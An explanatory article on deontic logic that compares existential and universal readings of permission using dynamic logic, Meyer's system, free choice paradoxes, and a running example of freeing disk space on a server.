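# When some ways of performing an action are unsafe: existential and universal permission

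## Actions, ways of performing them and safe states

In deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies permission, obligation and prohibition, existential permission and universal permission are two readings of the sentence "the agent may do A". The sentence is ambiguous because most actions, such as cleaning a kitchen, paying a debt or freeing space on a computer's disk, can be done in many ways, some of which may end badly. On the existential reading, the agent may do A if at least one way of doing A ends well. On the universal reading, the agent may do A only if every way of doing it ends well. Anyone who writes rules for people or machines faces this ambiguity, since a rule usually names an action without specifying how to do it.

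### Actions and ways

An action, in this sense, is a kind of thing that an agent can do, and a way of performing it is one particular performance of that kind. Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 work started modern deontic logic, drew the same distinction between "generic acts" and "individual acts" in "Act and Ability", a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). Murder is a generic act, while the murder of Caesar is an individual act, done by a specified agent on a specified occasion. Later writers mostly speak of action types and action tokens. *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* (Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy, 2015) uses the example of boarding a plane. A passenger may be able to choose between gates and between moments while the gate is open, and each combination of gate and moment is a separate token of the type "board the plane".

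Permissions nearly always name a type of action, not a particular instance, or token. Bentzen (2014), in *Action Type Deontic Logic*, points out that nobody names particular instances of toothbrushing before the act, and nobody could, because there are too many possible instances. He concludes that talk about types is indirect talk about tokens, with a hidden quantifier over those tokens. The dispute between the existential and universal readings of permission is about whether that quantifier is "some" or "all".

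The same performance can also fall under several actions. In Bentzen's example, a person who jogs to the beach to meet a friend is going to the beach, going for a run and meeting a friend. So a permission applies to a performance only under a description, and the same performance can be permitted under one description but not under another.

Von Wright's chapter also distinguishes the *result* of an act from its *consequences*. The result is part of the act by definition, so nobody has opened a window unless the window ends up open. The consequences depend on the rest of the world. Opening the window may cool the room, or warm it on a hot day. Whether an act is safe usually depends on its consequences. Freeing disk space by definition leaves the disk with more free space, but whether somebody has lost their only copy of a file depends on facts that the name of the action leaves out.

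### Transition systems and the two operators

A comparison of the readings needs a model of what each action can lead to. The usual one is a labelled transition system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* defines by three components:

- a set of states, each a way the world might be at a moment;
- for each basic action, a set of arrows between states, where an arrow from x to y means that some performance of the action, begun in x, ends in y;
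- a list of which basic statements are true in which states.

When an action has several arrows leaving the same state, performing it there can end in any of several states. Different performances that start in the same state and end in the same state share a single arrow, so the model does not represent the route between the two states.

Dynamic logic is a language for describing such systems. Vaughan Pratt developed it in the 1970s to reason about computer programs, and Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner soon gave it the simpler propositional form used below. It has two operators, "box" and "diamond":

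- **[α]φ**: after every way of doing α, φ holds.
- **⟨α⟩φ**: after some way of doing α, φ holds.

Each operator can be defined in terms of the other. ⟨α⟩φ means that not every way of doing α ends in a state where φ is false, so it is short for ¬[α]¬φ, where ¬ means "not". Both operators concern only the states in which performances end, so neither covers a performance that runs forever.

Two laws describe how the operators treat a choice. Write α ∪ β for "do α or β", with nothing to fix which. Then:

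[α ∪ β]φ holds exactly when [α]φ **and** [β]φ both hold.

⟨α ∪ β⟩φ holds exactly when ⟨α⟩φ **or** ⟨β⟩φ holds.

Adding another way of performing an action can therefore only make a box statement harder to satisfy and a diamond statement easier to satisfy.

### The two readings defined

Let *safe* be a statement that is true in exactly those states where no norm or safety requirement is broken. These are the safe states; all others are violation states. The two readings are then one formula each:

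**Existential permission:** the agent may do α if ⟨α⟩safe.

**Universal permission:** the agent may do α if [α]safe.

*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) traces the idea of packing all norms into one statement to Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger, who used a constant meaning "all normative demands are met". With this constant, saying that something is permitted means that it can be true while all demands are met. In 1979, Johan van Benthem used the same constant for a stronger notion of permission, on which something is permitted if its truth *guarantees* that all demands are met. In logics of action, J.-J. Meyer's 1988 system follows the existential pattern. Anglberger and colleagues defend the universal pattern for some cases and call it the "open reading".

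Von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, defined four concepts of conditional permission by choosing "some" or "all" twice, once for the circumstances the agent might be in and once for the permitted worlds that might follow. The second choice is the one at issue here, although his definitions concern possible worlds rather than performances of an action. The first choice explains why a verdict under either formula is always relative to a particular starting state.

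### Free disk space

Suppose an agent, which may be a person or a program, looks after a server whose disk is almost full. The action "free disk space" covers three ways of getting the job done:

1. Empty the cache, a store of temporary files that the server can rebuild. This always ends in a safe state.
2. Delete old backups. This ends in a safe state only if a second copy exists somewhere else.
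3. Wipe a shared folder that colleagues are using. This never ends in a safe state.

The agent may free disk space under the existential reading, because emptying the cache is a safe way to do so, but not under the universal reading, because wiping the shared folder is an unsafe way to do so. The choice laws give the same results, because the diamond formula is true if at least one disjunct is true, and the box formula is false if at least one conjunct is false.

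The backups do not affect either verdict as the action stands. They matter if somebody narrows the action to "free disk space without touching the shared folder", which leaves two ways of performing it. The existential verdict is still yes, and the universal verdict is yes if the second copy exists and no otherwise. Anyone applying the universal reading would therefore have to check for the copy before the agent begins, while the existential reading requires no such check as long as there is a cache to empty.

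An action with at least one safe way and at least one unsafe way is a *mixed action*. "Free disk space" is mixed whether or not the second copy exists. The full set of cases looks like this:

| Ways of performing the action | Example | Existential reading | Universal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one, and all safe | Empty the cache | Permitted | Permitted |
| Some safe, some unsafe (mixed) | Free disk space | Permitted | Not permitted |
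| At least one, and none safe | Wipe the shared folder | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| None at all | Delete old backups, when there are none | Not permitted | Permitted |

For actions that the agent can perform, the universal reading is stricter than the existential one, because if there is at least one way to perform an action and every way is safe, then some way is safe. The two readings disagree about a performable action only when some ways of performing it are safe and others are unsafe. They therefore agree about any action that can end in only one state from the agent's current state.

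The bottom row correctly reverses the order. If there are no old backups, "every way of deleting them ends in a safe state" is vacuously true, because there is no counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example includes a state with no arrows leaving it, where even the statement "false" holds after every execution of the available programs. The diamond fails in such a state because it requires that a performance exist.

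The universal reading permits impossible actions, and logicians differ on whether this is a defect. Anglberger and colleagues find it odd but philosophically harmless, since nobody can carry out what is permitted. Bentzen lists it among the objections to Ron van der Meyden's universal-style logic, but adds that van der Meyden had already seen how to fix it by requiring that the action have at least one possible execution. In the notation above, the repaired condition is [α]safe together with ⟨α⟩true. Other logicians accept the oddity. In the deontic action logic of *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019), only impossible actions are both permitted and forbidden. A quite different theory of permission has a similar result. In *Norm and Action* (Gifford Archives), von Wright observes that if permission is merely the absence of prohibition, then an agent is permitted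 to do anything it cannot do.

The harmlessness defence seems right if the model is complete, but it is weaker if the model has gaps. If the transition system omits all the arrows for an action α, [α]safe is true in the model, even though the agent may be able to perform α in the world. The existential formula would be false in the same situation, which is the cautious outcome. Anyone who uses the universal reading as a safety test therefore has a practical reason to add the extra clause, apart from any general objection to vacuous truth.

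### What settles the way

An arrow from x to y shows that an action can lead from x to y, but not what would make it end in y rather than in another state. The two formulas don't specify this either, though much of the argument over which to use depends on it.

In the disk example, the agent's choice mostly determines how the action is performed. The agent picks the cache, the backups or the folder, and if it knows its options and wants to stay within the rules, it can pick the cache.

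Whether the outcome is safe can also depend on other agents or on chance. While the agent deletes the backups, a colleague may be deleting the second copy, or the drive that holds it may fail. In Shi's example, a new factory on a river dumps 60 grams of a pollutant a day, an older factory upstream can dump anything up to 60, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100. The new factory's managers have made all their choices, but whether the fish live still depends on the older factory. In Shi's terms, dumping 60 grams "admits of" the survival of the fish but does not "ensure" it; dumping 20 grams would ensure it. Shi notes that the two notions coincide when there is a single agent and no chance, because a fully specified act then has only one outcome.

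Finally, the outcome may depend on the agent's later steps. Suppose no second copy exists, and the agent deletes some of the old backups to make room for a fresh one. Whether this ends well depends on whether the agent then makes the fresh backup. Dynamic logic can treat the sequence as one action, "α, then β". The box for this action is equivalent to a box for α containing a box for β, which means that after every way of doing α, every way of doing β ends in a state where φ holds. But somebody has to decide whether the permission covers only the deletion or also what follows.

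### "Weak" and "strong" permission

Much of the literature uses the labels "weak" and "strong" permission in several senses. Shi, like many logicians, calls the existential pattern weak and the universal pattern strong. Von Wright, in the chapter on norms that is also in the Gifford Archives, calls an act weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if it is not forbidden *and* the authority's norms cover it, roughly because the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar contrast, between what a code does not prohibit and what it explicitly permits. Anglberger and colleagues warn of the ambiguity in a footnote, but add to it by using "weak" and "strong" mostly for logical strength.

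Von Wright's contrast between strong and weak permission concerns where a permission comes from, rather than which ways of performing an action it covers. If a server's owner writes "you may free disk space", the permission is strong in von Wright's sense because it was granted explicitly. The agent still does not know whether the permission covers every way of freeing space or only guarantees that some way is acceptable.

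## The view that one safe way is enough

The existential reading goes back to an attempt to do without a separate logic of norms. In 1958 Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation, prohibition and permission in terms of ordinary necessity and possibility, using a single constant that stands for a penalty or sanction. As Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, summarises the proposal, doing a forbidden action entails that the sanction applies, and so does leaving an obligatory action undone. Permission needs no definition of its own, because Anderson kept the usual equation of "permitted" with "not forbidden". With □ for "necessarily", ◇ for "possibly" and s for the sanction, this gives:

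**p is forbidden:** □(p → s)

**p is permitted:** ¬□(p → s), which is equivalent to ◇(p ∧ ¬s)

The second line introduces "some". If p is forbidden, the sanction follows in every possible case in which p is true. So if p is not forbidden, there is some possible case in which p is true and the sanction does not follow. Anyone who defines prohibition as "certain to end badly" and permission as the absence of prohibition has therefore adopted the existential reading of permission. Anderson also assumed that the sanction is not inevitable (¬□s), since otherwise everything would be forbidden.

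The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* questions whether this explains what an obligation is. If the constant means that somebody has broken an obligation, the definition is circular. If it means that somebody is liable to punishment, the circularity is less obvious, but the entry leaves open whether the account is plausible. The formal use of the constant doesn't depend on the answer, and the dispute about permission doesn't either, because the universal reading can use the same constant.

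### Meyer's system of 1988

J.-J. Meyer carried Anderson's idea over from propositions to actions. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective from 2019, remarks that von Wright and Anderson both left it unclear whether they were writing about actions, and that much of the literature used propositions in its formulas but acts in its examples. Dynamic logic keeps the two apart. Let V be true in exactly the violation states, so that ¬V is another way of writing *safe*. Meyer's definitions are then:

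- **Forbidden:** Fα means [α]V. Every way of doing α ends in a violation.
- **Permitted:** Pα means ¬Fα. It is not the case that every way of doing α ends in a violation.
- **Obligatory:** Oα means F(not-α). Every way of not doing α ends in a violation.

Since ¬[α]V is equivalent to ⟨α⟩¬V, the second definition is existential permission.

Meyer's semantics also defines the ways of performing an action broadly. "Open the window" covers every performance in which the agent opens the window, whatever else the agent does at the same time. Opening it while turning on the heater and opening it while committing a murder are both ways of opening it.

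The law for choice follows in four steps:

1. "α or β" is forbidden when [α ∪ β]V holds.
2. By the box law for choice, this is so exactly when [α]V and [β]V both hold, which means that α and β are both forbidden.
3. "α or β" is permitted when it is not forbidden, so it is permitted when α and β are not both forbidden.
4. If they are not both forbidden, at least one of them is permitted.

In symbols, this is P(α ∪ β) ↔ Pα ∨ Pβ. Meyer warns that the box law used in the second step can fail in the full system, which can express not doing an action. The semantics treats "do a or don't do a", which covers every possible course, as no step at all. If doing a and refraining from it each take one minute, the clock is a minute ahead after either one, but not after the choice between them, because that choice counts as no step. The law holds for the choices discussed below, which are between single-step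 actions that leave other courses open.

The law for joint action, written α & β for "do α and β at the same time", starts from the fact that every performance of α & β is also a performance of α:

1. If every way of doing α ends in a violation, so does every way of doing α together with β. Hence Fα → F(α & β).
2. The same is true of β, so α & β is forbidden if either part is.
3. Reversing the implication, if α & β is permitted, neither part is forbidden. Hence P(α & β) → Pα ∧ Pβ.

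This law holds in only one direction. There may be a safe way to open the window and a safe way to turn on the heater, but no safe way to do both at once.

Both laws are instances of a more general rule. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum say that one action *involves* another when every state change the first can bring about is one the second can bring about too. Murdering someone gently involves murdering someone, and emptying the cache involves freeing disk space. If α involves β, then whatever holds after every way of doing β holds after every way of doing α. So if the general action β is forbidden, the specific action α is forbidden too, and if α is permitted, so is β.

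Meyer reports that when all norms share one constant, any action that leaves an existing violation in place counts as forbidden. For example, a borrower with an overdue library book would be forbidden to cook dinner. Using a separate constant for each norm avoids this problem. In the library database that Meyer and colleagues describe, one constant records that a particular person has failed to return a particular book, and it triggers only an obligation to pay a two-dollar fine.

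### The case for the existential reading

The main attraction of this view is that every action is either permitted or prohibited, and never both. A rule-writer needs to list only the prohibitions, because the permissions follow. A related legal ideal appears in the maxims that there is no crime and no punishment without a law. In *Deontic Logic and the Theory of Conditions*, von Wright connects these maxims with the question whether anything not prohibited is permitted, which would leave a legal order without gaps. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen appears to have held that legal orders are necessarily gapless, while most legal theorists think it depends on the particular order. Von Wright explains this disagreement by distinguishing two concepts of permission. If "permitted" just means "not forbidden", legal orders have no gaps by definition. On his stronger concept, doing the permitted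 thing guarantees some further condition, and the claim that there are no gaps is substantive and may be false.

When a gap closes by definition, we learn little about the law itself. But closing it is useful in practice, because anyone who has checked an action against the full list of prohibitions knows there is no third category to check.

Defenders can also appeal to how people use the word "forbidden". In *Contextual Permission*, Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994) consider an agent who may open a window provided that the agent closes the door at the same time. They observe that nobody would normally say that opening the window is forbidden in this case. This suggests that an action is forbidden only if every normal way of performing it is unacceptable. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", one acceptable way is therefore enough for permission. Dignum and colleagues do not draw that conclusion,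 since they want to replace Meyer's definition of permission with a stricter one, but their observation about prohibition supports it.

The existential reading also does not ban an action because of its worst performance. Almost every action can be performed in some terrible way, especially if the ways of performing it include whatever else the agent does at the same time. Dignum and colleagues accept that this is a difficulty for their own definition, since hardly any action is acceptable in combination with *every* other action when the other action can always be murder. An unrestricted universal reading would forbid even opening a window. They respond by restricting which accompanying actions count. A universal reading can therefore overcome the difficulty, but someone has to work out the restriction, which the existential reading does not need.

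Another argument for the existential reading is that it avoids forbidding safe ways of performing an action. Suppose somebody refuses to permit "free disk space" because one way of doing it is to wipe a shared folder. If not permitting an action means forbidding it, the refusal forbids every way of freeing space, including emptying the cache, which harms nobody. On the existential reading, freeing disk space is permitted because one safe way is enough. But the argument works only if "not permitted" means "forbidden". Someone who accepts a middle category can refuse permission for the general action, permit emptying the cache, and forbid neither. Dignum and colleagues consider this category an advantage because they think many actions are neither permitted nor forbidden in general.

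I think the best argument for this reading, and the one that depends least on how people talk, is about rules that trap the agent.

Suppose α is obligatory but not permitted. Then every way of not doing α ends in a violation, and so does every way of doing it, so the agent cannot avoid a violation. Dignum and colleagues state it as a law of all systems built like Meyer's that if α is obligatory and not permitted, everything is forbidden. Meyer's system does not rule out such conflicts, because it does not contain the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. A rule-writer therefore has to check for existential permission. If α is both obligatory and existentially permitted, at least one way of doing α ends in a safe state. The absence of universal permission would not show that there is a conflict, since there might still be a safe way to do α.

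### The president and the gun

The standard objection starts with the law for choice. If α is permitted, then "α or β" is permitted, whatever β is. Dignum and colleagues give this example:

- You may talk to the president.
- Therefore, you may talk to the president or shoot the president.

The inference is valid in Meyer's system because talking to the president is a safe way of doing "talk or shoot". But a person who hears the conclusion will take it as an offer of two options. Von Wright likewise says that in ordinary speech, someone told that they may do this or that normally understands that they may do either. Logicians call this the free choice principle, and the existential reading does not satisfy it. Meyer and colleagues also list a milder example, in which permission to mail a letter implies permission to mail it or burn it.

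The word "or" seems the obvious source of the problem. Meyer responds that the choice in his system is "imposed rather than free", so the agent does not pick the branch. He and Wieringa also developed a system with separate operators for free and imposed choice, though Meyer and colleagues admit that it is complicated.

The second example shows why a better treatment of "or" cannot be enough:

- You may fire a gun while aiming in the air.
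- Therefore, you may fire a gun.

Neither sentence contains "or". The inference uses only the law for joint action: if α & β is permitted, α is permitted. Yet the conclusion is misleading in the same way as before, because it omits the condition that made the firing acceptable. Dignum and colleagues show that the resemblance is exact. Every firing of a gun is either a firing with the gun aimed in the air or a firing with it aimed elsewhere, so "fire a gun" is equivalent to a choice between the two:

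P(fire & aim in the air) → P((fire & aim in the air) ∪ (fire & not aim in the air))

This has the form of the president example. The choice already exists because one can fire a gun in more than one way. The same is true of permission to "free disk space", which follows from permission to empty the cache. A new account of "or" would not affect such cases.

Reversing the inference in the gun example gives a statement about prohibition: if firing a gun is forbidden, then firing a gun while aiming in the air is forbidden. Most people would accept that from a sign reading "No firing of guns". Someone who accepts this statement but rejects the inference about permission must give up the idea that permission and prohibition are opposites. The alternative is to keep them as opposites, reject both the statement and the inference, and let general prohibitions have unstated exceptions. Dignum and colleagues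 note that real prohibitions often have exceptions, such as a ban on opening a window that does not apply to the person replacing it, but they assume for their analysis that the rule-writer states each exception explicitly.

### Whether the bad ways stay forbidden

Defenders reply that both conclusions are harmless. "You may talk to or shoot the president" means only that the norms do not rule out every way of doing one or the other. Shooting the president is still forbidden, and no one can derive permission to shoot from permission to talk or shoot in Meyer's system. Similarly, permission to fire a gun is consistent with a prohibition on firing it at people. Meyer and colleagues claim more generally that all the paradoxes of deontic logic are harmless except those about what to do after breaking a rule. They attribute some of the trouble to confusing the formal operators with everyday words,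 so they advise using the operators in their formal sense and taking care when translating a specification into or out of ordinary language.

The reply is correct as a point of logic. It also fits the view, which Shi attributes to most researchers, that existential and universal permission both make sense. Some formal systems include both, such as *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014), which has one permission predicate for actions allowed in some scenarios and another for actions allowed in every scenario. Even the critics of Meyer's definition later kept it alongside their own. In *Free choice and contextually permitted actions*, Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa introduce a weak and a strong permission within one logic of action.

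The reply is less helpful to someone who has only the permission to go on. Suppose a new administrator finds a note saying "You may free disk space", and can see the cache, the old backups and the shared folder but doesn't know which are safe to delete. On the existential reading, the note means that at least one of the three is safe. If deleting either of the other two would be a violation, an administrator who picks at random will go wrong two times out of three. Adding ten disastrous ways of freeing space would make a random choice far more dangerous, but the note would still be true.

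The administrator does better with a list of prohibitions. Azizah al-Hibri, whose survey of the deontic paradoxes Dignum and colleagues discuss, pointed out that the inference about choice leaves out whether the second option is admissible. With that information, the permission becomes useful, because if "α or β" is permitted and β is not, then α is permitted. Repeating this step, the administrator can cross off the folder, then the backups if no second copy exists, and arrive at the cache. Dignum and colleagues object that the original inference remains valid even with the extra information. A more practical difficulty is that the administrator needs a complete list of prohibitions and must be able to tell in advance which of them a given deletion would break. Where both conditions hold, the administrator relies almost entirely on the prohibitions, and the permission adds only the assurance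 that at least one option will remain.

Much also depends on who chooses the way. Dignum and colleagues interpret Meyer's permission as leaving the choice to the actor, so whether a violation follows depends on what the actor picks. If the choice is instead imposed, as Meyer suggests, the administrator would be sensible to wait until somebody specifies which way to use. In both cases, the note alone is not enough to act on.

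Prohibitions do not have this weakness. An administrator who reads "Freeing disk space is forbidden" knows to avoid all three ways. This follows from the definitions, because Fα is a claim about every way of doing α, whereas Pα is a claim about only one, which it does not identify. Von Wright observes that a permission of the weak kind amounts to a "need not" statement, which here means that the administrator need not refrain from freeing disk space. That is useful to somebody checking whether the rules can be followed at all. Somebody about to delete files needs a narrower permission, such as "You may empty the cache", which names an action that is safe however it is done.

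## The view that every way must be safe

An administrator who finds the note "You may free disk space" mainly wants to know whether to go ahead. On the universal reading, the note is true only if every way of freeing space ends in a safe state, so the administrator can use any of them.

Von Wright came close to this view in *An Essay in Deontic Logic and the General Theory of Action* (1968). In a passage that Anglberger and colleagues quote, he says that "it is permitted that p", with no circumstances specified, most naturally means that p is permitted "no matter what the circumstances are". This is about circumstances rather than ways of acting. He came closer elsewhere in the book, where, according to Dong's *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning* (2017), he explains permission as freedom to choose between all the alternatives that the permitted thing covers.

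Dignum and colleagues adopt the universal reading, defining permission, Pα, as [α]¬V. Their argument starts from the maxim that agents should avoid violations. It is therefore cautious to apply prohibitions and obligations as widely as possible, because they limit what an agent may do, and to grant permissions narrowly, because they add to what the agent may do. The argument is about prudence, and they say they did no linguistic research to support it.

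The name "open reading" comes from Jan Broersen's work on dynamic deontic logic. Anglberger and colleagues illustrate the reading with a passenger, Ann, who may board a plane through the front or back door, both of which are legal under the boarding regulations. They treat permission as a sufficient condition, so if Ann performs an action of the permitted type, what she does is acceptable.

### A permission to act on

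The universal reading is most useful to somebody who has no other guidance. An administrator with a universal permission to free space can choose any way of doing so, by habit or at random, without breaking a rule or needing a list of prohibitions. If somebody adds a disastrous way of freeing space, the permission becomes false, and whoever issued it has to withdraw or narrow it.

A universal permission also extends to detailed plans. Suppose the administrator may free disk space and decides to do so by emptying the cache at midnight. Every performance of this plan is a way of freeing disk space, so the plan is permitted too. In general, if α involves β and β is universally permitted, then α is universally permitted. Existential permission instead passes from the specific action to the general one, which is little help to somebody working out how to carry out a general instruction.

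The drawback is that the rule-writer has to do the checking. Before writing "You may free disk space", the server's owner must consider every way of doing it, including ways that only the administrator would think of. An owner who cannot do this must either withhold a useful permission or grant one that may be false. Most of the objections below are versions of this problem.

Whether [α]safe is true depends on the starting state, so a permission that was true on Monday may be false on Tuesday if somebody has since deleted the second copy of the backups. The administrator can skip further checks only if the server is still as the owner assumed.

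### The free choice principle

The free choice principle follows from the universal reading in three steps:

1. Suppose "α or β" is permitted, so that [α ∪ β]safe holds.
2. By the box law for choice, [α]safe and [β]safe both hold.
3. So α is permitted and β is permitted.

On this view, permission to do α or β implies permission to do each, so P(α ∪ β) → Pα ∧ Pβ. Permission to talk to the president no longer implies permission to talk to or shoot the president, because that would require every way of shooting the president to be safe.

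Anglberger and colleagues also argue in the opposite direction. Suppose an action is permitted although one of its performances is unacceptable. The action is equivalent to a choice among all its performances, "t₁ or t₂ or … or tₙ", so this choice is permitted although one of its options is not. This violates the free choice principle. Anyone who accepts the principle for all actions, including those so specific that they have only one performance, must therefore accept the universal reading.

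The free choice principle cannot simply be added to a logic of existential permission. If α is permitted, the existential law implies that "α or β" is permitted, and free choice then implies that β is permitted. Since β can be anything, a single permission would make everything permitted. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, call this the permission explosion problem and repeat an example from the literature, in which being permitted to order soup implies that you are not obliged to pay the bill. Von Wright had already identified the mistake, which is to combine two inferences that are valid for different concepts of permission.

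Ordinary speech doesn't always support the free choice principle. Dong discusses an exception from the linguistic literature: "Detectives may go by bus or boat – but I forget which." The speaker knows that one means of transport is allowed and isn't offering a choice.

The universal reading also makes negated permissions too weak. "You may not eat the cake or the ice cream" normally rules out both. If "may" expressed universal permission, the sentence would deny only that every way of eating one or the other is acceptable, so the cake might still be allowed.

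Some linguists therefore think hearers infer free choice by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative, while others include it in the meaning of the sentence. Including it is difficult because free choice conflicts with a variety of classical logical principles, as Goldstein (2019) shows in *Free choice and homogeneity*. A sentence can also convey that both actions are allowed when "or" joins two permissions, as in "x may A or x may B", a form Ciardelli and Guerrini (2026) discuss in *Against wide scope free choice*. Neither definition of permission predicts this, since a statement that one of two permissions holds does not imply that both do.

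The linguistic evidence shows that people often use "may" to offer a choice, which an existential permission does not do. But this evidence does not show that "may" always expresses universal permission, and the detectives example suggests that it doesn't.

### Obligation as the weakest permission

If permission is a sufficient condition for acting acceptably, it is natural to treat obligation as a necessary one. Anglberger and colleagues develop this into a theory of obligation, although they note that the open reading does not require it. Let OK be the set of all acceptable performances. Then:

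- **α is permitted** if every performance of α is in OK.
- **α is obligatory** if α is permitted and every performance in OK is a performance of α.

The obligatory action therefore covers all the acceptable performances and no others. In logic, a weaker description covers more cases, so "free disk space" is weaker than "empty the cache". The obligatory action is the weakest permitted action, because anything weaker would include an unacceptable performance.

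Their main example is Peter Singer's case of a passer-by who sees a small child drowning in a shallow pond. The argument that saving the child must be the weakest permission goes as follows:

1. Suppose the passer-by ought to save the child, and may do so, but also has a weaker permission.
2. Let the weaker permission be "save the child or avoid ruining your shoes".
3. One way of doing this is to keep the shoes dry and let the child drown.
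4. On the universal reading, that performance is permitted.
5. But it violates the obligation to save the child, so there can be no such weaker permission.

The argument requires that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which is a strong assumption when permission is universal. The passer-by might save the child by sacrificing another, so not every way of saving the child is acceptable, and "saving the child" without further conditions would not count as permitted. Anglberger and colleagues therefore describe the obligatory action as saving the child in a way that meets all the other requirements of morality.

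In this theory, an action can be unpermitted even though the agent has no obligation to refrain from it. The passer-by isn't obliged to take off their shoes, but keeping them on is not permitted either, because one way of doing so is to walk away. The theory also avoids Alf Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Burning the letter is not acceptable, so "mail it or burn it" is not permitted, and therefore not obligatory.

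A drawback of this view is that an agent has only one obligation at a time, apart from equivalent descriptions of it. Suppose the owner requires the administrator to free disk space and to log every deletion. The administrator's one obligation is to do both in an acceptable way. "Log every deletion" is not an obligation by itself, since the administrator could delete the shared folder and log that deletion.

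Governatori and Rotolo object that this is too restrictive for law, where a single obligation can have legal effects that the whole set does not. In their example, a company's full list of obligations makes it a corporation, while some of those obligations would be enough to make it a partnership. Their objection is a good reason not to use the theory for legal records that list duties separately. It does not affect the open reading of permission, which can be combined with other theories of obligation.

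### Impossible actions

The universal reading also permits impossible actions. For example, Dignum and colleagues' definition permits an agent to end all activity in a deadlock at any moment. They consider this harmless because their system also forbids it.

Anglberger and colleagues give an example in which it seems reasonable to permit an action that the agent cannot perform. Olivier is driving on a stretch of the German Autobahn with no speed limit, in a car that cannot go faster than 90 km/h. He may drive faster than 90, though he can't. But this permission seems reasonable because the road has no speed limit. If the limit were 100 km/h, the theory would also permit Olivier to drive at 150, only because his car cannot go that fast.

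Meyer's 1988 paper already contained a definition that avoids this. As Anglberger, Dong and Roy (2014) report in *Open Reading without Free Choice*, Meyer defined a separate "free choice permission" that combines the two readings:

⟨α⟩safe ∧ [α]safe

This is equivalent to adding ⟨α⟩true to [α]safe, the repair described earlier. Broersen later dropped the first condition, that the action can be performed. Keeping it slightly weakens the free choice principle. Suppose there are no old backups, and emptying the cache is safe. Then "empty the cache or delete old backups" satisfies both conditions, but "delete old backups" fails the first. Free choice therefore holds only between actions that the agent can perform, which seems acceptable because denying permission for an impossible action doesn't remove any options.

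### Buying a gun and not paying for lunch

A more serious objection is that a universal permission for α also permits doing α together with any other action, since doing α and β together is one way of doing α. Permission to fire a gun, for example, would include permission to fire it at the president. Dignum and colleagues accept this inference as natural on their definition. They think we should instead change how we translate ordinary permissions into logic.

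When somebody says "You may buy a gun", they argue, the permission covers buying a gun and nothing further. They express this with an operator called "only". In their semantics, a performance is a set of events that happen at the same time. If the only events are buying a gun and shooting the president, then:

- "Buy a gun" covers {buy} and {buy, shoot}.
- "Only buy a gun" covers just {buy}.
- "Only buy a gun, and shoot the president" covers nothing, because {buy} contains no shooting.

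Permission to "only buy a gun" still implies permission to "only buy a gun, and shoot the president", but the second action is impossible. The vacuous permissions described in the previous objection are therefore useful, because they make the unwanted inference harmless.

The operator works less well on a similar example by Sven Ove Hansson, known as the vegetarian's free lunch. If you may order a vegetarian lunch, then on the universal reading you may order one and not pay for it. Adding "only" doesn't help, because failing to pay is not an extra event, and the performance {order} is already a way of ordering without paying. Dignum and colleagues prove that such combinations are impossible, but only for actions described without negation, which excludes "do not pay". The rule-writer has to mention payment, for example by permitting customers to order lunch and pay for it. The simplified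 semantics also leaves out sequences of actions, so "only buy a gun" does not rule out shooting somebody the next day.

### Whether anything is left to permit

"Only" is also too strict, as Dignum and colleagues acknowledge. With it, a permission to open the window would cover only people who do nothing else while opening it. Dropping "only" brings back the problem that hardly any action is acceptable in every combination. They look for a middle position using the idea of a *safe context*, a set of accompanying events that make no relevant difference.

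More precisely, they choose a set of properties to track, which must include the absence of a violation. A set of events is a safe context for α if doing α together with any of those events still guarantees every tracked property that doing α alone guarantees. If the tracked properties concern the room's temperature, watching television can belong to a safe context for opening the window, but turning on the heater cannot. If doing α alone is permitted, so is doing α in a safe context.

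The relation can hold in only one direction. Suppose you may close the door, whether or not you open the window at the same time, but may not open the window while leaving the door as it is. Opening the window is then part of a safe context for closing the door, since closing the door is acceptable either way. But closing the door is not part of a safe context for opening the window, because opening the window is acceptable only if you also close the door.

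Finding the largest safe context for an action can be difficult. Dignum and colleagues reply that in practice one usually needs to check only whether a particular event belongs to a safe context. That is true, but the check still requires knowing which combinations lead to violations.

Anglberger and colleagues face the same objection about boarding a plane. Permission to board does not normally cover boarding without a valid pass or with oversized hand luggage. They offer two replies.

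The first is to describe the permitted action more narrowly. If boarding with oversized luggage is forbidden, then either the permitted action was really boarding without oversized luggage, or the regulations need revising. This works well when the exclusions are few and known. They acknowledge that listing everything that would make a performance unacceptable may be as hard as listing all the conditions that guarantee an action can be carried out, which research on reasoning about actions often assumes nobody can do. They claim only that the objection does not show that listing the exclusions is impossible in every case.

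The second reply is that permissions can have unstated exceptions. Someone who says you may donate part of your salary each month doesn't mean you may donate it and then steal the same amount from your neighbour. On this view, the open reading is a default. When an exceptional case comes up, the rule-writer refines the permission, and the open reading applies to the refined version.

Unstated exceptions make the universal reading more realistic but weaken the main argument for it, because an agent must then be able to recognise exceptions before acting. A person can easily tell that a stolen donation is an exception, but an administrator who does not know that colleagues use the shared folder cannot tell that wiping it is one. A narrower description avoids this problem but requires more work from the rule-writer.

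### Actions that are neither permitted nor forbidden

On the universal reading, a mixed action is neither permitted nor forbidden. This still gives the agent some guidance, though a critic may deny it. Because there is a safe way to perform a mixed action, the sensible response is to look for a narrower action that is permitted.

The gap also changes what follows when an obligatory action is not permitted. In Meyer's system, everything was then forbidden. Dignum and colleagues point out that, on the stricter definition, α can be obligatory and not permitted in general while α together with certain other actions is permitted. The agent can then fulfil the obligation without a violation by performing such a combination.

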